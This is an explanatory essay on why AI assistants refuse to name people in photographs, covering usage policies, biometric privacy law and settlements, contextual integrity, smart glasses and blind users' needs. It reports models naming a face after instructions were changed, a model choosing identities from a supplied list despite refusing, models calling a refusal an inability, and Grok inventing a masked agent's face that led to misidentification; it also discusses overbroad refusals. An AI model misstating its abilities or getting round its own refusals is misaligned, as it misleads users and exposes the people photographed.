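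Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) extended the business rules to all users. It also announced bans on inferring race or religious beliefs from biometric data and on systems that infer people's emotions for purposes such as interrogation. GPT-4V's rules on sensitive traits overlapped with these bans, but OpenAI built its rules into the model's replies, while Anthropic's restricted what customers could build. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reworded the section on law enforcement and said this did not change the limits on tracking and biometric monitoring. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026 in its entry *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. None of these texts contains a general rule against telling a user who is in a photograph. That rule appears only in the developer guide, which cites the policy as if the policy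 contained it.

### What "cannot" and "refuses" tell a user

The "cannot" in the developer guide could mean either that Claude is unable to name people or that customers are not allowed to use it for this.

Anthropic puts the sentence at the top of a list of limitations, followed by Claude's trouble with blurry pictures and with counting large numbers of small objects, which suggests that "cannot" means Claude is unable to do it. The guide advises users to provide a clear picture, turn it the right way up and try a better prompt. That is sensible advice for the real weaknesses on the list, but it doesn't help with a refusal. A user who takes "cannot" literally might keep photographing the same face in better light, and one who follows the advice about prompts may end up doing what the usage policy forbids.

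Amazon also mixes inability with refusal. AWS says the Nova models "do not support the capability" to identify people and "will refuse" if asked. Amazon's and Anthropic's lists both include people identification, spatial reasoning, counting, inappropriate content and healthcare, in that order, and their entries on counting are almost identical. One company probably adapted the other's text, or both worked from a common source, so they may not have arrived at their written rules against naming people independently. Amazon's rule is broader as written because it also covers documents and videos. Taken literally, it would stop Nova from reading the name on a scanned business card, which Amazon probably didn't intend.

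The models can be just as unclear. In the 2025 test, Mistral's model named Obama, but when given the same instruction with the tester's portrait, it replied that it could not identify people in images. An accurate reply would probably have been that it did not recognize the man.

In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec. It is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether the section covers refusals. If it does, a model that recognises a face and answers "I can't identify this person" would seem to break it.

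A user who is told that an assistant won't name people, rather than that it can't, has a reason to ask why or to try a competitor. The person in the photograph is affected too. If she believes that AI assistants can't recognise faces, she may be less careful about posting pictures of herself with her name attached, and models learn to recognise her from those pictures.

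## The case that refusals answer legal risk

No major developer appears to have said that it blocks face identification to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it mentioned in passing the laws that govern face analysis. People who think the law explains the refusals therefore base their argument on developers' incentives.

A developer gains little from letting its assistant name faces. Most people use an assistant to write, code or look things up, and few would cancel a subscription because it won't name a stranger in a photograph. The possible costs are much larger, because in Illinois and Texas a company can owe money for every person whose face it scans without consent. The developer usually can't get that consent, because the person in the picture isn't the one using the assistant. To ask for it, the developer would first have to identify the person, which already requires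 consent. On this view, refusing every request to name a face is the cheapest way to avoid the legal risk.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of "hand or face geometry". Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data and may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it.

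The act makes no exception for public figures, so a company needs the same release from a senator as from a stranger. A cautious developer might therefore treat the two alike, which could be the argument missing from OpenAI's 2023 system card. The developer also can't tell from a photograph whether someone lives in Illinois, so it would have to apply the rule everywhere.

Individuals can sue under the act and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The company may also have to pay their legal fees. According to Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, the state's Supreme Court has never required plaintiffs to show that a scan did them real harm.

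In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the burger chain White Castle, that a company breaks the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act every time it scans someone without consent, including repeat scans of the same person. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that a person can recover damages at most once when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method.

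Suppose an assistant names 100,000 Illinois residents in five photographs each, and a court decides that every answer involved an unlawful scan:

- Under the 2023 ruling there are 500,000 violations. The developer could owe $500 million if it was negligent and $2.5 billion if it was reckless.
- Under the 2024 amendment there are at most 100,000 recoveries, worth $100 million or $500 million.

OpenAI wrote its launch rules for GPT-4V while the 2023 ruling was in force, so its lawyers would have considered the higher figures.

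The amendment limits recoveries less strictly for disclosure, which the act restricts separately. A resident can recover once for each recipient. If five users each learned a resident's name from an assistant, and a court accepted that the answer disclosed biometric information, the resident might recover five times.

Companies rarely pay close to these amounts. Techlicious' *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit* describes a case over the iPhone's Photos app in which about 6.5 million people could in theory claim $5,000 each. But Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2025) lists two much smaller settlements, one of $8.75 million for about 660,000 Illinois students, or about $13 each, and one of $47.5 million for at least 150,000 people, or at most $317 each. At those rates, settling with the 100,000 residents in the example would cost the developer between $1.3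 million and $32 million.

A large developer could afford that, but naming faces would have to bring in enough money to cover both that and the cost of defending the case. The suit against Apple began in 2020 and, as 9to5Mac reports, went through four amended complaints and years of discovery before the court let it proceed as a class action in June 2026.

### Texas and the largest settlements

The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures a record of their face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue, but the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, so 100,000 violations could lead to penalties of up to $2.5 billion.

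Since January 2026, the law has stated that a picture on the internet doesn't by itself count as consent unless the person in it made it public. If the conference posted the photograph of the woman at the lectern, a developer couldn't treat the posting as her consent.

In the same amendment, the Texas Legislature exempted the training and offering of AI systems, but a system loses the exemption if someone uses it to work out who a particular person is. This gives developers a direct legal reason to refuse. An assistant that describes faces probably keeps the exemption but may lose it if it answers "Who is this?" The exemption came more than two years after GPT-4V launched, so it can help explain why developers keep the refusals but not why they introduced them.

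Most of the figures below come from two complaints that the law firm Loevy published in 2026, *Meta BIPA Complaint* and *Google BIPA Complaint*. Loevy is suing both companies, so it has an interest in presenting them as repeat offenders. The Facebook amount comes from Techlicious, and the Clearview AI amount comes from Privacy World.

| Company | Claim | Settlement | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Illinois, photo tagging | $650 million | 2021 |
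| Google | Illinois, face grouping in Google Photos | About $100 million | 2022 |
| Meta | Illinois, Instagram | $68.5 million | 2023 |
| Meta | Texas | $1.4 billion | 2024 |
| Clearview AI | Illinois and other states, face search | Value of a 23% stake in the company, about $51.75 million | 2025 |
| Google | Illinois, schoolchildren's faces and voices | $8.75 million | 2025 |
| Google | Texas | $1.375 billion | 2025 |

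Meta's payment to Texas equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, which is a small number for a company with millions of users in the state. Google's payment is a less direct guide to the legal cost of using face data, because that settlement also covered voiceprints and location tracking.

These companies were all accused of processing faces or voices on a large scale, often with systems designed to group or match them. An assistant that names a politician when someone asks is doing something different, and no settlement shows how much a court would make a company pay for it.

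### Facebook and Microsoft pull back

Facebook and Microsoft had both retreated from face recognition before chat assistants could analyze photographs. In November 2021, nine months after a court approved the $650 million settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It did not attribute the decision to the settlement, although the timing suggests a connection. Facebook still faced claims over its past use of the technology after the shutdown, and it settled with Texas almost three years later.

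In June 2022 Microsoft restricted the face recognition service it sold to other companies, requiring customers to apply for access and explain what they wanted it for. It also withdrew tools that guessed people's emotions, gender and age, citing privacy, the risk of discrimination and the lack of scientific agreement on what counts as an emotion. At the time Microsoft was defending an Illinois class action over a collection of face photographs, but it didn't give the lawsuit as a reason.

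These retreats fit the legal explanation but don't prove it, since a company could have made the same announcements because its views had changed. Microsoft continued to offer identification to customers it had approved, so a cautious company needn't refuse everyone. This is feasible when the customer is a business that can collect consent from its own staff, but a chat application with millions of users can't vet each of them in the same way.

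### When numbers count as a face scan

Under the Illinois act, photographs are not biometric identifiers, so a developer doesn't break it merely by receiving one. A plaintiff has to show that the software derived something from the picture that counts as a scan of face geometry. A vision-language model turns the picture into lists of numbers, and courts disagree about when the act covers such numbers.

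One of the most important rulings concerns a man who never used Facebook. Clayton Zellmer's friends uploaded photographs of him, and he sued over what Facebook's tagging feature did with them. The feature worked in four steps:

1. It looked for faces in the photograph and cropped them.
2. It centred and scaled each crop.
3. It computed a string of numbers, which Facebook called a "face signature".
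4. It compared the signature with the stored face templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, and then deleted it.

The trial judge ruled for Facebook, partly because he thought it could not get consent from every stranger in its users' photographs. Judge Nelson of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). The act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers people who have no relationship with the company, even if asking them is impractical. This ruling strengthens the argument from consent, because a developer can't excuse itself by saying it had no way to reach the woman at the lectern.

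Facebook won anyway. The court held that the act covers only data that can identify someone, and that a face signature could not identify Zellmer. According to a Facebook product manager, nobody could reverse the numbers in a signature to recover information about a face, and Zellmer's evidence did not contradict him. The company kept templates only for its users, so it had nothing to match Zellmer's signature with. The court left open whether a company "collects" a signature that it deletes within a fraction of a second.

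Four days earlier, a federal judge in Illinois had also dismissed a case partly because the data did not identify anyone. That case concerned PhotoDNA, software that turns images into codes to spot known images, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*.

An assistant's developer would be in a weaker legal position than Facebook was. Facebook's signature could not identify Zellmer without a template to match it against, but a model's weights can contain the link between a face and a name. A model can name Barack Obama by combining the numbers it computes from his photograph with the links stored in its weights. It probably can't do this for someone with few captioned pictures online. If courts followed this reasoning, a developer would run a greater risk with famous faces than with unknown ones, and would therefore have a legal reason to make its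 assistant refuse to name celebrities.

The Ninth Circuit's reading of an Illinois statute is not final. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, predicted that litigation would slow down a lot if other courts followed the ruling, but thought they might split over it instead. In the Apple case, a federal court in Illinois had already held in 2020 that the act applies if a company *could* use its scans to identify people, whether or not it does. Apple says that its data can't be used to reconstruct a face and isn't linked to a name. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of three classes of iPhone users, without deciding whether Apple broke the law.

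The 2020 test is awkward for a developer that relies on refusals, because a model that recognises Obama but declines to name him could still identify him. In the 2025 test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 named him after a change of instructions, which is the kind of evidence a plaintiff would look for.

### The first suits against assistants

Plaintiffs have now used the Illinois act to sue over general-purpose assistants. Bott (2026), in *XAI Hit With Ill. Biometric Privacy Suit Over Grok Photos*, reported a case filed in Cook County in September against xAI, which develops the assistant Grok. At least two more cases followed in federal court in October. One plaintiff, Cesar Padilla, had uploaded selfies and asked for a professional headshot, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026).

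The other federal plaintiff, Scott Wilson, challenges Grok's analysis of faces as well as its editing. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Not Just A Selfie* (2026) summarises his complaint. Wilson accepts that xAI may receive photographs, but objects to the separate representation of the face that Grok allegedly derives from them. He relies partly on Grok's replies to users who ask it to rate their looks. Grok comments on the angle of the jaw and the tilt of the eyes, and Wilson argues that it can't do this without measuring them.

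That inference may be wrong. A model could have learned the vocabulary of face measurement from text and applied it loosely to a general impression, as a person might call someone's jaw square without measuring it. National Law Review's *When AI-Generated Images Trigger Biometric Privacy Risks* reports that the cases are at an early stage and that it is still unresolved whether Grok performs biometric processing at all.

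Google faces a similar lawsuit over its assistant Gemini. The plaintiff, John Adams, uploaded a close-up of himself in late 2025 and asked for a LinkedIn portrait showing him in a suit with tidier hair. He says Google should have got his written consent first, though Cities 92.9 points out that he supplied the photograph and requested the edits himself.

None of these plaintiffs complains that an assistant named anyone. If their theory is right, the developer breaks the law when the model analyses the face, before it replies, so refusing to name the person can't prevent the violation. Amazon's virtual try-on tool, which shows shoppers wearing products, has led to a similar case. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* reports that the federal appeals court that covers Illinois allowed that case to proceed as a class action.

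A developer could solve much of the legal problem with selfies by adding a consent screen, but for photos of strangers it would have to blur the faces before the images reached the model, as Microsoft did in Bing in 2023. That year OpenAI stopped hiding faces and trained its model to refuse instead. This made the product more useful but left more of the facial analysis in place, so a company that cared only about legal exposure would have kept the blur.

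Refusals don't protect companies from claims over training data either. Knowing Machines' *PM v. OpenAI* describes a suit filed in June 2023, in which some Illinois plaintiffs accused OpenAI of using scraped pictures of their faces to train image generators such as DALL-E. The suit was not about naming people, but it means that OpenAI was already dealing with the Illinois act three months before it launched GPT-4V. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta is fighting a similar claim by arguing that its financial services subsidiary exempts it from the act, which does not apply to certain financial institutions.

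A refusal still has some legal value in Illinois. If an assistant's comments on a jaw can serve as evidence that it scanned a face, a correct name would be much stronger evidence, because it would also show that the data can identify someone. Under the reasoning in Zellmer's case, a developer would also benefit from being able to say that its assistant "cannot" identify people. That might explain why Anthropic and Amazon describe a refusal as an inability, although there is no direct evidence that lawyers chose the wording.

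### Why Google and Meta made a different choice

Google and Meta have paid far more over face data than any other company in the table, yet models from both named Obama in July 2025. Meta had settled with Texas in 2024, and Google paid its Texas settlement in November 2025. The models that refused came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company is known to have paid a large settlement over face data. If fear of these laws were enough to produce a blanket refusal, Google and Meta should have been the first to adopt one.

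Their lawyers may have concluded that recognizing someone from training is not a face scan. They may also have judged that a politician is unlikely to sue because an assistant correctly named them in a campaign photograph. These companies seem to have found the risk of naming famous people acceptable, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have made the same judgment under the same laws. The difference could be due to how much risk each company tolerates, or to reasons that have little to do with lawsuits.

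The comparison provides less evidence about private people, because the 2025 test did not show whether any of the models would name a private person it recognised. Someone named this way would have more reason than Obama to object, and the developer would have no easier way to ask for their consent.

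## The case that refusing protects the people photographed

The Illinois act covers people who never used the service that scanned them. Many defenders of the refusals think those people would deserve protection even if no law mentioned them. They point out that strangers in public can see you but mostly can't name you. A woman on a train knows that other passengers can see her face, her book and the stop where she gets off, but she doesn't expect them to learn her name. Without it, they can't easily find out where she works or what she posted online ten years ago. If anyone with a phone could get her name by asking an assistant, she would lose that protection without doing anything differently.

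### Contextual integrity on a train

When OpenAI asked the public in 2023 whether a model should name Alan Turing, it cited *Privacy in Context* (2009) by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum but didn't explain her theory, which she calls contextual integrity. She argues that privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret or that people control their own data. Those norms allow a doctor to send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

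To describe a flow of information, Nissenbaum specifies whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. An assistant that names faces would change four of the five for the woman on the train:

| | Ordinary train journey | With an assistant that names faces |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman, by being there | The assistant |
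| Recipient | People in the carriage | The user, and anyone he tells |
| Kind of information | Her looks and what she is doing | Her name, and whatever a search for it turns up |
| Terms | Others may glance at her, and she decides whom to tell her name | The user asks, and she never finds out |

Public places have privacy norms too, which answers the common objection that people give up their privacy when they go out in public. On a train, for example, it is acceptable to look at other passengers but not to compile a file on them.

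Nissenbaum counts a break with existing norms against a new practice but doesn't treat it as decisive. She then asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, or wider values, better than the old one did. Naming an unconscious train passenger so that a paramedic can find her medical records might pass that test. Telling a curious man across the aisle who she is does nothing for rail travel and gives her a reason to avoid it.

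Contextual integrity doesn't support refusing in every case. The conference organisers printed the name of the woman at the lectern in the programme to tell the audience who was speaking, so an assistant that names her to someone in the hall follows the norms of the conference. The theory justifies a blanket refusal only if an assistant can't tell which setting it is dealing with. This is plausible, since a user can crop out the train or claim to be at a conference.

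### What happens when someone gets a name

A man who has photographed a stranger needs her name before he can look up her address. But many stalkers are former partners who already know their victim's name, so an assistant that works out where a photograph was taken may be more dangerous to these victims than one that recognises faces. The exception is a victim who has moved and changed her name. Her former partner could use face recognition to match an old photograph of her to a captioned one from an office party, which would give him her new name.

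A photograph of a protest march can show hundreds of faces. An employer or a government that could identify them all would have a list of who attended, which nobody at the march could have made just by looking around.

These harms occur only when the assistant names the right person, but a wrong name can hurt someone who isn't in the photo. As models get better at recognising faces, they should misname fewer people but be able to expose more. Refusing prevents both harms so, unlike OpenAI's argument from inaccuracy, the ethical case for it doesn't weaken as accuracy improves.

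The best-documented cases of face recognition naming the wrong person involve the police. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters after a face recognition system matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry still of a man stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In February 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking after another false match. Prosecutors dropped her case the following month. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on a face match alone.

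No chat assistant was involved in either arrest. The software gave officers a possible match, and they treated it as a confirmed identification. Chat users could easily make the same mistake, because an assistant tends to state one name confidently, without a match score or a list of alternatives.

In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, social media users asked xAI's Grok to show the agent without his mask. Grok couldn't recover his face from the image, so it invented one. Users then attached a name to the picture and directed their anger toward at least two men with that name, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and a gun shop owner in Missouri, neither of whom was the agent. A rule against naming people wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Grok had supplied a face rather than a name.

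### The I-XRAY demonstration

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how quickly a stranger could get from a face to a home address. They used a pair of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which anyone could buy for a few hundred dollars, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). ID Tech Wire's *Harvard Students Connect Meta Ray-Bans to PimEyes Face Search, Provoking Privacy Concerns* and other reports describe how their system, I-XRAY, worked:

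1. The glasses recorded video of the people in front of the wearer.
2. The students' software sent the faces to PimEyes, the face search engine.
3. A large language model compiled personal details about each person.
4. The wearer got a name, a phone number and a home address, sometimes within seconds.

404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that the system could also find family members. The students tested it on strangers without their knowledge, including on the Boston subway. They wanted to warn people, so they didn't release the code. In response, Meta pointed out that the glasses have a small light that shows when they are recording.

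I-XRAY is strong evidence that naming strangers is dangerous, but weaker evidence that assistants' refusals prevent the naming. PimEyes matched the faces, and the language model combined the search results. A model that refuses to name faces may still summarise text about a person. Refusing to compile a private person's address and phone number would be a better safeguard at that step, and OpenAI's Model Spec already calls for such a refusal in its example about a company's staff.

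### How much an assistant adds

An assistant that relies only on its training would be a poor tool for stalking, since it would recognise few strangers. But some people are famous enough for a model to recognise and lack the protection that comes with money or office. They might include a teacher whose video went viral or the victim of a widely reported crime. The direct danger is probably greatest for them. There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone stalking a stranger after a mainstream assistant named her from her face alone. That could be because the refusals work, or because the models couldn't have identified strangers anyway.

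The danger grows when an assistant can read a name badge and search the web, or compare a face with other material the user supplies. *MultiPriv*, first released in November 2025, tested the second ability using 40 invented people, to avoid exposing real ones. Each had a written profile and ten linked images, such as face photographs, fingerprints and travel records. The study tested more than 50 models on tasks in English and Chinese, although not every model took every task.

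In the re-identification task, the model received identity information about several people and a separate picture of a face, and had to say whose face it was. The other reasoning tasks included judging whether two pictures showed the same person and working out a patient's home address from a medical report and other documents. The first two columns of figures below are for re-identification, and the last two cover all the reasoning tasks:

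| Model | Right name, English | Right name, Chinese | Refused | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.2% | 4% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.8% | 85.9% | Under 1% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 60.0% | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 46.7% | 45% | 91% |

OpenAI's models scored lowest of these four because they refused most often. When they answered, they were right at least as often as the others.

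When asked in English to choose which of several supplied identities belonged to a face, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 86.6% of the time, so it can't have refused more than about 13% of those questions. In the July 2025 test, the same model wouldn't name Barack Obama. Its refusal to name people apparently didn't extend to choosing from a list, and a user who already suspects who a stranger is could exploit that difference.

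GPT-5 also refused more often when the researchers told it to reason more. It refused 30% of the reasoning tasks at the low setting, 50% at medium and 68% at high. Customers often choose this setting to control cost and speed, so the people in their pictures could get more or less protection for reasons unrelated to privacy.

These results don't show that a model could name a stranger on a train, because the researchers supplied the names. The pictures were also made partly with image generators and Photoshop, and two synthetic pictures of one person may be easier to match than two candid photographs taken years apart. The refusal rates need similar caution, because refusing to connect names and documents the user already has may protect nobody.

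### If anyone can already use PimEyes

Someone who wants to name a stranger can already use a face search engine, so critics conclude that refusals inconvenience honest users and barely slow down a stalker. Meta used a similar argument to defend its interest in face recognition for glasses. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that the company told The New York Times that some such products "already exist in the market".

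Defenders reply that ease of use and the number of users matter. To use a face search engine, people have to know it exists, go to its website, and often pay to see where the matches came from. An assistant is already on their phone, and asking it takes one sentence. Someone who would never set out to track a stranger might still ask who she is out of curiosity. If the assistant names her, he can look her up or message her, and she can't make him forget her name.

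Even rare misuse adds up in a popular product. Meta sold about seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. If the glasses could name strangers and one owner in a thousand looked up one person a week, that would be 7,000 lookups a week, or about 364,000 a year.

This reply is stronger for casual intrusion than for determined stalkers, who will find another service. It also depends on the assistant having a face search tool or a database of face templates, so it is a better argument against giving assistants those tools than against letting them name the few people they can recognize from training.

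### Meta's plans for smart glasses

Glasses would make naming a stranger even easier, since the wearer wouldn't need to take out a phone. MacRumors, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta has discussed since early 2025 whether to add a feature called "Name Tag" to its glasses. The wearer would ask Meta's assistant who someone was and get information about them. Meta considered offering it first to people at a conference for the blind, but didn't do so.

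According to an internal document from May 2025, Meta planned to launch the feature when civil society groups "would have their resources focused on other concerns." This suggests the company expected strong objections and timed the launch to avoid them.

Meta was considering at least two versions of the feature. One would recognise people the wearer already knew through a Meta service. This looks acceptable under contextual integrity, because the wearer would get a name that the other person had already shared. It would be especially useful to blind people. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped to help them identify people "just like sighted people do". Another version would also recognise strangers who had a public account on a service such as Instagram. A woman who posts pictures of her pottery under her own name has agreed to let strangers see the pottery and the name, but not to let anyone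 who passes her on the street connect that name to her face.

In June 2026 WIRED found code for the face-recognition feature in the app that Meta's glasses use. The feature did not appear to be switched on, although Meta had added core parts of it as early as January (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). According to Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, it would have turned a captured face into a face template and compared this with templates on the wearer's phone.

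Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the removal a victory and credited the public outcry (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *VICTORY*).

Two families sued Meta in September, alleging that it had extracted face templates from Facebook and Instagram photographs for the feature. PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes Meta's response that nothing had shipped to consumers, that it had made no final decision, and that "we are not building a universal face database". WIRED had reported that the app was designed to fetch templates from Meta's servers. Meta's statement and WIRED's report could both be true if each phone received templates only for people its owner knew.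 Meta had not launched the feature by December 2026.

People in view of the glasses may not know the camera is on. On newer models, the recording light stays off when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*. Meta says these features don't currently use face recognition. If it added Name Tag and the light stayed off for that too, the woman on the train would have no sign that someone was looking her up.

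Belgium, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Spain raised this problem in a joint paper in November 2026. They accepted that smart glasses can help people with impaired vision, but warned that the people recorded often didn't choose the device and can do little to object (Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*).

Google has taken a stricter approach with its glasses. Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* describes how the paired phone hides bystanders' faces before the images reach Gemini. Google also forbids developers from building face recognition for the glasses, although it isn't clear whether the software would stop an app that broke this rule.

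In July 2025 Gemini named Obama and six other public figures from uploaded pictures. Google seems to have decided that a photograph of a politician should be treated differently from a live view of a passerby. That distinction fits contextual integrity better than a single rule for all faces does, though Google may have made it for legal or commercial reasons.

### Making a model forget a face

Refusals leave the link between a face and a name in the model's weights, so a change of instructions can be enough to get the name. Unlearning would protect people more thoroughly because it tries to remove that link. It would matter most for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can try to train away the refusals.

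Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, built an early test of this. They wanted the model to forget private facts about a person while keeping its ability to describe her face. Because they couldn't know which real people a model had learned about, they first taught it about invented ones:

1. They took 400 synthetic faces and gave each an invented identity, including a name, an address, health records and a criminal history.
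2. They wrote 20 questions and answers about each face with GPT-4o's help, 8,000 in total, and trained a vision-language model on them.
3. They chose 5% of the faces, or 20 people, for the model to forget, and kept the other 380 to check what it still remembered.
4. They applied four unlearning methods and tested whether the private facts were gone.

The simplest method runs training in reverse. Training normally lowers a number called the loss, which for a single word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right word. If the model assigns the right name a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. Reverse training raises the loss, which reaches 4.61 when the probability falls to 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so the method can keep raising it long after the name has been removed and damage other information stored in the model.

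Two of the other methods try to limit this damage. One continues ordinary training on the 380 people whom the model should remember, so it minimises

loss on the people to keep − loss on the people to forget.

The other penalises the model for drifting from its earlier answers about those 380 people. The fourth method, essentially refusal training, replaces the private answers with replies such as "I cannot answer that."

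None of the four methods worked well. Generally, the more a method made the model forget, the less useful the model became. Refusal training stopped the model from answering the private questions and made it only slightly less useful, but the facts were still in the model. Ma and colleagues showed this with a membership inference attack, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. Even after refusal training, the attack indicated that the model had been trained on the private answers. The experiment was small and used invented people, but it is direct evidence that a model can learn to withhold a fact without forgetting it.

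Even a perfect method for removing a person's information from a model would leave practical problems. The person would first have to suspect that the model could identify her. The developer would then need her name and photographs to know what to remove, so she would have to hand over the same information she wanted removed. And if the assistant could use a face search tool, it could still look her up afterward.

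## The case that the refusals are too broad

Critics of the refusals can accept that strangers deserve protection and still object that a rule against naming anyone also blocks requests that put nobody at risk. The harm is clearest for blind and low-vision people. A sighted passenger can recognize a colleague on a train, but a blind passenger may not know she is there unless she speaks, and an assistant that won't name faces can't tell him.

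### What blind users asked for

OpenAI saw early evidence of this problem in 2023, during the Be My Eyes pilot. Testers repeatedly said they wanted to know what people looked like, including themselves, people they met and people in social media posts. One was grateful for descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died. OpenAI didn't publish how many testers wanted names as well as descriptions.

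On 18 September 2023, while OpenAI was still blurring some faces, Be My Eyes responded to its users' frustration in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company argued that without descriptions of faces, blind people struggled to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. It wanted the app to describe "a woman with short grey hair, smiling" without identifying her as "your aunt". The company wrote that "we aren't talking about facial identification", which raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve.

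That was a sensible request a week before launch, but it doesn't show that blind people want only descriptions. In *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (Zhao and colleagues, 2018), nine participants wanted details about the people in their pictures, especially who they were. One was afraid of posting a picture of her mother instead of one of her son. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) cites research in which blind people wanted to identify people they knew while moving through public places.

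Blind and low-vision people may want names in more situations than they want physical descriptions. For *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (2021), Stangl, Verma and colleagues interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about what they wanted to know about images in different situations. A summary on the accessibility site A11y Paradise, apparently of this study, reports that people wanted names or identities in all five situations, but height and hair colour in only one. If the summary is right, a description of someone's appearance is often a poor substitute for their name.

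What people want to know about a picture also depends on where they find it. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) found this in another study, with 28 participants, reported in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* Microsoft, describing Stangl's research, gives the example of a photograph of a person. Readers might want to know about the setting if the photograph appears in a news story, and the person's race or how attractive they are if it appears on a dating site.

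Some blind people are wary of image descriptions that mention race, gender or disability. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender about how descriptions should handle these details, and warned that AI could amplify existing biases. Samples this small can show why some people want names or fear mistakes, but not how common either view is. They also don't settle whether the people in the pictures would mind.

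### What Be My Eyes allows now

Be My Eyes (2026) announced in March that it had reached a million blind and low-vision users. As of August 2026, its AI tool described faces but didn't identify anyone, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*. In Illinois it didn't describe faces either.

The company believes that its descriptions comply with the Illinois biometric law, but says it restricts them there as a precaution, to protect the service for everyone else. The explanation describes the 2008 law as 15 years old, so the company probably wrote the explanation in 2023 and has kept the restriction since. A blind woman in Chicago therefore can't have the app describe her own face, even though she is the only person in the picture and the company thinks the description would be legal. She can still call one of its sighted volunteers for a description.

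OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* promoted the tool as able to match the "context and understanding" of a human volunteer. A volunteer who recognised Barack Obama in a photograph could presumably name him.

Outside Illinois, the Be My Eyes tool describes people in some detail. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) found that it told users about people's gender, age, hair and ethnicity. Under its launch rules, GPT-4V refused most requests about age and race, so OpenAI had either relaxed those rules or allowed Be My Eyes a looser version. Participants liked the detail, but eight had found descriptions inaccurate or insensitive. Three said the tool had got someone's gender wrong, in one case because it mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair.

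Such mistakes are also a reason to be cautious about giving names. A blind user who gets a wrong name usually can't compare the picture with others of the same person, as a sighted user can, and might greet a stranger as a friend.

### Public figures, old photographs and the news

Sighted people lose less from these refusals because they can often find a name elsewhere. But some refusals are still hard to defend on privacy grounds. Obama's campaign wanted people to know who was in its photographs, and a senator speaking at a rally expects the audience to know her name.

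The case for identifying people who have died is even easier to make. In *Person identification evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that GPT-4V wouldn't name prominent people who had died. OpenAI's own question about Alan Turing concerned such a person. But a looser rule would be of limited help with old photographs, because a model that knows Turing's face would rarely know the other people in a staff photograph from 1940. An archivist trying to identify them would get either no answer or a guess.

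Refusals can also hinder people who are checking the news. Suppose a picture of a man hitting a police officer spreads online with a local councillor's name attached. A reader uploads it with the councillor's official portrait and asks whether they show the same man. GPT-4V's launch rules also barred this kind of request, known as verification. If they are different men, the refusal protects nobody and leaves the councillor falsely accused.

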